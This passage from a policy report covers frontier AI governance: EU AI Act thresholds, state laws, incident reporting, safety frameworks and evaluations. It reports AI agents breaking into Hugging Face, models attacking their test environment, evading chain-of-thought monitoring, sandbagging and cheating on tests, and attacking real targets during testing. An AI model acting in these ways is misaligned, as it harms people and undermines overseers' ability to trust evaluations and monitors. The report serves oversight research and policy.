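The count also leaves out the computation used to run a model after deployment. Recital 111 counts only work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations solves a hard task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct result, 100 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 attempts of a million tokens each take about 2 × 10^19 operations, or 1/500,000 of the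 threshold.

Xavier concludes that rules tied only to training scale are likely incomplete. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate those answers, but it doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the large model.

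Compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Inspectors can check the figure against hardware records, and a developer can't lower it by making the model do badly on purpose. The filter also spares universities and small firms that could never afford large training runs from having to prove their models are safe. Recital 111 calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and the Act lets developers contest the result. The filter can work well enough if regulators have a way to add the models it misses.

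### Designating a single model

In the EU, the Commission can add a missed model by designating it individually, even if the model doesn't pass 10^25 operations. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and computation, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

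Annex XIII also lists the model's input and output modalities, including "multi-modality", and refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". The Commission could therefore consider exceptional visual ability even if the model is ordinary at text. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might program poorly but read screens better than any rival and be able to operate a bank's payment software. It would fall below the compute threshold, but its skill with screens would count towards designation, as would its autonomy and use of tools, which the European Commission says can be decisive.

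To put a model under the strictest duties, the Commission would have to show that the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and accepting images isn't enough to show that. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a threshold for any modality. MMMU-Pro would be a poor basis for one, because it no longer separates the best models and they can answer many of its questions without the pictures. OSWorld 2.0 would be better for computer use, if the Commission fixed the version of the test and the tools allowed. The Commission could add such a test without a new law, because it can update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

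The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts who serve for two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members, so 31 of the 60 would have to agree. The Commission can then request documents or test the model, but it doesn't have to.

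The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and the panel's first contribution was informal. In July, an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then supplied questions for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, to send to OpenAI and Anthropic.

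According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The questions came about three months after the attack, which is nearly enough time for the length of tasks AI can complete to double at METR's latest rate.

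### The code of practice and the scope of the Act

The most detailed EU rules for these models are in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. When technology or standards change, the AI Office can organise a revision of the code without a vote in Parliament. But a revised code binds only the companies that accept it. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the current code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance another way.

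Officials can also apply existing wording to new situations. The July attack came from models under test, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example.

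The Commission can adopt a new interpretation of the Act in a day, but a court could overturn it years later. Until then, neither side would know for certain which tests the Act covers.

### Reviews, expiry dates and audits

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have let a state agency reset the threshold itself from 2027.

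The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) schedules a general review for 2 August 2029. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, software horizons would double four or five times between December 2026 and that date.

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Xavier proposes quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public institutions. At METR's latest rate, software horizons would grow tenfold between yearly reviews and 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones.

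Another option is to tie reviews to events instead of dates. Xavier suggests that tighter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions should start automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Among other triggers, Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise their assumptions about how much time they have when a model completes several-week software projects on its own.

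That trigger could be met soon. METR's longest time horizon on software tasks was at least 16 hours in May 2026. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around January 2027. But success on half of METR's test tasks is weak evidence that a model can complete such projects at work. Lawmakers would therefore have to name the test and the success rate in advance, or companies and regulators would argue over whether the trigger had been met. For computer use, they could choose fully completing half the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

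An expiry clause forces a review, because the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Such a clause in the 1958 US ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals would have made Congress reconsider the ban as the science changed. But a useful safeguard could also lapse because legislators can't agree. By contrast, the Commission's power to change the compute threshold renews automatically when its first term ends on 1 August 2029, unless Parliament or the member states object.

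Three state laws signed in 2026 rely on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers of the most advanced models. In California, AB 1405 began as a proposal to have AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers.

An auditor can respond to new kinds of failure every year without waiting for the legislature. For example, an auditor who learned that a model refused dangerous requests in text but followed them in a photo could add photos to the next audit. This helps less if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, because a company with a weak plan can pass easily.

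### Incident reports

Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than any of these reviews. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines:

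- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

A software horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about 10% in 15 days, so these reports could reach a regulator before models have changed much. They would also show how models fail outside benchmarks, which matters for visual ability because the benchmarks measure it poorly.

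A short deadline doesn't help if the event falls outside the definition of an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in might not fit any of the four. The Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover this definition, so the legislature would have to notice the gap itself.

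### Rules that need little updating

Lawmakers can also write rules that don't mention any particular technology or level of ability. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the AI Act was designed this way. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A hospital system that misses one fracture in ten might meet that standard today and fail it in 2030, when better systems are available, without any change to the law.

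But somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means for X-rays, and in the EU that is largely up to the bodies that write technical standards. The EU postponed the first high-risk duties by 16 months, partly because these bodies hadn't finished their work, so the law's general wording moved the delay from writing the law to writing the standards.

Courts can apply the same liability rule to any model. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent that processes scanned invoices has a 1% chance each year of causing €200 million in losses. If a court would make the company pay in full, the expected cost is €2 million a year, and the company should be willing to spend up to that much each year on a safeguard that removes the risk. A start-up with only €10 million could lose no more than that, so its expected cost is €100,000 a year and it has far less reason to pay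 for the safeguard.

The EU has extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This should help someone injured by a faulty medical device, but it helps much less against an attack that causes more damage than the developer could pay for.

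A third option is to regulate the company instead of the model, which LexisNexis discusses as an alternative to compute thresholds. SB 53 already does this in part, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike a compute threshold, a revenue threshold doesn't become less effective when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Company-wide rules can also cover models that a company tests or uses internally but never sells. If the AI Act had worked this way, the Commission would have had less need to argue about whether the Act covered the models behind the July attack.

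The EU's code of practice contains rules of this kind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires developers to assign four responsibilities for serious risks: overseeing them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties make equal sense for models with 16-minute and 16-hour horizons.

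Yet 15 months after the code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment. General rules may need less rewriting than a compute threshold, but companies still need to know what those rules require. Rules that apply only above a revenue threshold can also miss small developers, which could distil a leading model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one.

### Uncertainty, delegation and capture

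Adaptable rules make it harder for companies to plan. If the Commission lowered its threshold while a company was halfway through a long training run, the company could face duties it hadn't budgeted for, though the veto period would at least give it three months' notice. Designation is less predictable, because the Commission weighs several criteria without a formula. A designated company can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons, by which time it may have released a newer model. A company that wants certainty could prepare for the strictest duties, but this costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one.

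Critics of delegation object that unelected officials would be making important choices. The EU limits this danger by allowing Parliament or the member states to block a delegated act and companies to challenge a designation in court. These checks do little if the Commission fails to act, and its record so far makes that the more immediate concern.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Researchers and civil-society groups had already urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Political pressure may make it hesitate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A trigger written into law would make it harder for officials to delay a decision because of such pressure, but it could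 also force them to act on a misleading test result.

Capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules, is harder to guard against. AI developers know their own models best and can pay experts to attend every meeting on a standard or code. The EU tries to balance their influence in its Advisory Forum, which also advises on standards. In November, the forum's members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

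Auditors have a similar conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them, because a strict auditor may lose the client. A register makes it easier to exclude auditors with a bad record but doesn't remove the conflict. A state could do more by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and publishing their findings. It would still need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and those staff would have to learn new tests about as often as the auditors do.

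## Can safeguards triggered by capability tests be ready in time?

A safeguard triggered by a capability test can be ready in time if the trigger is set far enough below the dangerous level, or if the developer holds the model back until the safeguard works. OpenAI has relied on both. In 2026 it gave a model its first "High" rating for hacking ability and, seven months later, gave another its first "Critical" rating. It delayed parts of the second model's development and release to finish the protections. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and AI research. No threshold in the companies' policies appears to specifically address reasoning about images, video or screens.

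### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the idea behind most of these policies: if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until it is. The main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model crossed that line, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, would have to reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice. It would also have to make theft of the model's parameters very unlikely, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

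The commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because it requires safeguards whenever the dangerous ability arrives and little beyond testing if it never does. It also gives a company something to plan for. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire far more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting its security standard in time.

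Testing whether a model can help novices make a biological weapon is hard. An ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. That would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe, but the experiment is still slow and expensive. Most tests, such as written questions about biology, are therefore much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous yet, but a good result doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making safeguards mandatory once tests show that the ability is near.

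### What the companies' thresholds cover

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which abilities require which safeguards. These frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its November models, covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

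In 2024, as Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI's rules let it release only models rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. In 2026 it released a model rated Critical, after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The two ratings aren't directly comparable, since the 2024 rating took safeguards into account and the 2026 rating describes what the model can do. Under both systems, the release decision depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.

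Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has capability thresholds for weapons and for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. A model crosses the lower one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, roughly the rate at which more computation and better methods together improve models.

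The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "Critical Capability Levels" but, unlike the other two companies' policies, didn't specify which safeguards each level required. Google DeepMind planned to choose safeguards case by case until a later version assigned them to levels. An outsider could therefore learn that a model had crossed a level without knowing what the company had to do about it.

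Under the frameworks, visual ability counts only if it contributes to the harm a model could do. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the vision tests in the baseline safety checks, alongside attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Better vision could still push a model over a threshold. In one test that Karnofsky suggests for biological weapons, the model has to work out what has gone wrong from a photo of laboratory work in progress, and it could improve at this without learning more biology.

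This is mostly sensible, because a threshold based on MMMU-Pro would require safeguards for models just because they did well on college exam questions. But some harms come mainly from visual abilities. A model that could identify strangers in street videos would not reach a threshold in any of OpenAI's three categories through that ability alone, however quickly it improved. OpenAI could still train the model to refuse such requests, but no threshold would require it to have that safeguard ready first.

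### How early the trigger must come

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build and a model's ability doubles every T months. While the developer builds the safeguard, ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). To finish before models reach the dangerous level D, the developer has to start at

trigger = D ÷ 2^(L/T)

If a safeguard takes nine months to prepare, its trigger must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level when ability doubles every three months, but at about two-fifths of that level when ability doubles every seven. The table is based on the assumption that models become dangerous when they can do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The nine months and the 40 hours are invented, and companies rarely publish how long their safeguards take to prepare.

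| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Factor below the dangerous level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Example | 8.0 | 5.0 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR, software tasks, November 2026 | 5.7 | 7.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | UK AI Security Institute, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 3.8 | 10.6 hours |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks, 2025 | 2.4 | 16.4 hours |
| 8 months | UK AI Security Institute, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 2.2 | 18.3 hours |

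A company that is unsure of the doubling time can't be sure where to set the trigger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A company relying on the November figure would have set its trigger at 18.3 hours. If the February figure was right, models would have gone from 18.3 to 40 hours in a little over five months, and the safeguard would have been almost four months late. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than the February trend predicted.

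An early trigger is safer but has drawbacks. If the company assumed a doubling time of three months and the true one was seven, the safeguard would be ready a year before anyone needed it and might block useful work during that year. OpenAI expects the safeguards on its Critical model to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

The formula also assumes that ability rises smoothly, but it jumps with each new model. In the worst case, one model falls just short of the trigger and the next is far beyond it. A cautious developer would therefore add to L the interval between models and the time it takes to test them. With two and a half months between models and two weeks of testing, L rises from nine months to twelve. At METR's latest doubling time, the trigger would then have to be set at four hours instead of seven, which is about 10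 times below the dangerous level instead of 5.7 times.

All of this requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Time horizons provide one for software and hacking. The tripwire for biological weapons is a "substantial chance" that an attacker succeeds with the model's help, and there is no obvious way to measure an eighth of that ability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so a developer could get nine months of warning by setting the trigger 10.5 points below the dangerous score. But someone would first have to decide which score is dangerous, and a general score is a poor measure of any particular danger.

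The calculation is fairly easy for only one kind of multimodal reasoning, computer use. Its time horizon seems to double every three to six months, so a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare needs to be triggered at a horizon 2.8 to 8 times shorter than the dangerous one. If a bank regulator considered agents dangerous once they could complete a ten-hour job in payment software, the trigger would lie between 75 minutes and about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was about 16 minutes in June 2026, by a rough estimate from its two OSWorld scores, so a regulator who started then would probably have had time. For tests like MMMU-Pro, nobody seems to have proposed a dangerous level.

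### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are the best available test of this arrangement. In December 2025, the company gave its first warning that some coming models might reach the High rating, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported. It gave the warning because its models' scores had risen from 27% to 76% in three months on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

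| Date | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Coming models may reach High in cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | First model treated as High |
| Early August 2026 | Critical "cannot" be ruled out for GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra rated Critical |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, rated Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol rated Critical |

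If OpenAI had waited for the first High rating to start building a safeguard that took nine months, it would have finished in November, two months after the first Critical rating. Instead, it strengthened its protections with each launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still describes several weeks of delays to parts of Astra's development and release. Less than a month passed between the August statement and the Critical rating, so the formal rating by itself gave hardly any warning. The earlier High rating was much more useful because it left time to build some safeguards.

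The safeguards had improved by September. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the remaining 8.5% getting through, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Attempts probably aren't independent, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI also has other layers, including programs that scan conversations for abuse and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

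It is less clear whether Astra had become better at staying within its instructions. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and made it possible to attack the surrounding test system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right, but a model's good behaviour in one test is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

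A safeguard can also lose some of its value when the next model arrives. In September OpenAI introduced additional monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, to catch unauthorised actions. Eleven weeks later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. It had also noticed a drop in resistance to attempts to get around the rules and adjusted both new models in response. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value soon, though he accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular escape attempts.

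GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders with a High rating for AI self-improvement, a level none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter containment for its internal work. The risks it lists include a model quietly altering test results or training data, which could leave later safety decisions based on false evidence.

OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users, which gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, though there has been little independent checking. The defenders' advantage won't last long if open-weight models keep following closely. The lag AISI found in hacking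 is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag applies to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027, and restricting access to Astra would then achieve much less.

### Anthropic's policy without a pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. It removed the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with external review.

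The pledge protected against setting the trigger in the wrong place. If a trigger comes four months late, a developer that waits for the safeguard loses four months of sales, while one that doesn't wait leaves the model without the safeguard for those months. A company that stops alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, and the risk to the public might then be no lower. But companies are also most tempted to skip safeguards when competition is close, so an exception for close races removes the pledge when it is most needed.

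Whether Anthropic has crossed its higher threshold for AI research is now disputed. After METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, judging from her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, wasn't surprised. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any of its models has crossed the threshold.

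Whether safeguards can be ready in time depends on how much of the acceleration the models themselves caused, and METR and nostalgebraist disagree about that. If much of it came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, the models could have improved twice as fast without being able to speed up research dramatically. Published estimates of the acceleration also changed within about six weeks, from at least 1.5 times the old rate in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.9 times in METR's estimate.

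Thresholds based on a rate of progress also give late warnings, because nobody can measure a change in the rate until some time after it happens. METR, for example, used a year of results from after October 2025. If the danger is that AI speeds up its own development, a test that needs a year of faster progress gives no lead time. Anthropic's lower threshold, automating entry-level research, works better as an early warning because researchers can test it on a single model.

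### Who runs the tests, and how quickly?

Developers do most of the testing themselves, with some help from outside groups such as AISI, which was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years of research. AISI sometimes works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the two published the results of joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published a joint assessment of the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026.

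Private evaluators test models for particular dangers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

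METR has gone further and worked inside companies, where evaluators can study models that the public never sees and how staff use them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. A safeguard that a company finishes only in time for public release would come too late to prevent this.

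The table compares how long some of this work takes with the interval between two of OpenAI's leading models.

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 weeks |
| AISI: from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra to AISI's published hacking results | 2 weeks |
| AISI: building its hardest hacking test | 5 months |
| METR: access to Anthropic for its study of AI research | 11 weeks |
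| METR: from its plan for company-wide risk assessments to the first report | 4 to 7 months |
| European Commission: from the Hugging Face attack to its expert panel's questions | about 3 months |

Evaluators can easily run an existing test in the time between two model releases. Building a new test, or investigating a company properly, takes at least as long as OpenAI took to replace its best model. Smaller releases are more frequent. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists reports on new image and voice models and several October updates, in addition to the two November launches, which were 12 days apart. Outside evaluators can't study each of these in depth. METR says it may publish a model's time horizon well after release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited.

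The European Commission doesn't need a company's permission to ask for information, which gives it an advantage over METR and AISI. But requesting documents only helps if somebody has already run the tests, and if the Commission tested models itself, it would face the same shortage of good tests.

### When the test is too easy

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and it had been released nearly three months before AISI published the results.

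The network had no deliberately planted weakness. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no password for the company's systems, and had to take control of the research department's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to do this, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Success rate can no longer rank the two GPT-6 models because both always succeed, but the drop in time and cost still shows considerable progress.

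The results don't prove that the models could break into a well-protected company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance would improve the results, so the test could understate what a skilled criminal could do with the same models.

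Models have also reached or neared the maximum score on other hacking tests. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the tasks AISI uses to estimate its doubling times. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws because Astra might have seen the old ones in training. Other tests still leave room for higher scores. Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, and in April GPT-5.5 failed almost 29% of AISI's hardest exercises, according to Digital Today.

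A model can also fail a test without lacking the capability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office network before reaching the equipment, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model's results on AISI's simulated networks were also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A company that tested with a smaller limit might decide that its model was below the trigger for safeguards, when a customer who could pay for more tokens could get it well past that trigger.

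### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test can do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and so avoid triggering a safeguard. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. On OpenAI's own tests for the High level in biology, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the model probably noticed the tests and held back, deliberately or not.

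That is possible, but tests often disagree for less worrying reasons. SecureBio, another evaluator, found improvements on some tasks and declines on others, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. The disagreement still matters for the trigger, because a company that relied only on its own result would conclude that the danger had stopped growing, while Sequitur's result would be a reason to prepare for the next level. OpenAI has started to prepare for a Critical rating in biology anyway.

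It may be difficult to hide from an AI agent that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

Cheating can inflate scores. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking tests, and a run that succeeds by cheating may trigger a safeguard for an ability the model doesn't have. That error is safer than a missed warning, but after several false alarms a company may start to ignore warnings.

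Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine hacking test at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted to attack a software supplier, and tightened the security of its tests. Safer test environments take time to build, which makes it harder to keep up with new models.

### Access and redaction

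Most outside testing depends on the company's consent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the rules for choosing external reviewers, what they may see, and what Anthropic may remove from its published risk reports. Anthropic can rewrite that policy, as it did in February.

For its study of Anthropic, METR interviewed about 15 staff and saw internal test scores, computing figures and forecasts for a future model. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything it liked from it. METR kept the right to say how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted parts. A regulator deciding whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold would therefore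 have METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it without the developer's permission. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 this way and reported that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. But if they had found it dangerous, its developer couldn't have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. A test of an open-weight model is therefore useful as a trigger only if it takes place before release, when evaluators still need the company's permission.

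A law can replace that permission, as those in Illinois and the EU partly do. The US Congress could also subpoena METR's full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz has urged. Congress would then see the evidence for the claim that the threshold has been crossed, without Anthropic having to publish it.

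## Could slowing AI development give governance time to catch up?

A slowdown could help governance catch up, but only if it covers all the leading developers and somebody uses the time to build safeguards or put rules in place. At recent rates, a one-year delay would postpone about three doublings of the time horizon on software tasks. The pauses that companies made in 2026 mostly lasted weeks and had no visible effect on the published trends. The main proposals for a slowdown concern AI in general, especially the use of AI to build better AI, and none appears to set a separate limit for visual ability.

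### What supporters want to limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request but points out that it is for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

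Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for that in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what could go wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

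- Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The second step is legally difficult, presumably because rivals that agree to hold back products can break competition law.

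The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had already drafted four options for US law in *How to pace the US frontier*. On 30 November, Amodei added his own proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: pause | All work on more capable models, for example by reserving 100% of computing power for customers | Auditors inside the companies |
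| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Computing power for research, by reserving 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | Auditors, and anyone who reads the published work |
| AI Futures Project: older models | AI research with the help of models less than nine months old | Auditors who review what the models are doing |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1% a month | Several outside assessors, whose estimates are averaged |
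| Amodei: waiting period | Use of a much more capable new model to develop its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Evaluators inside the companies |
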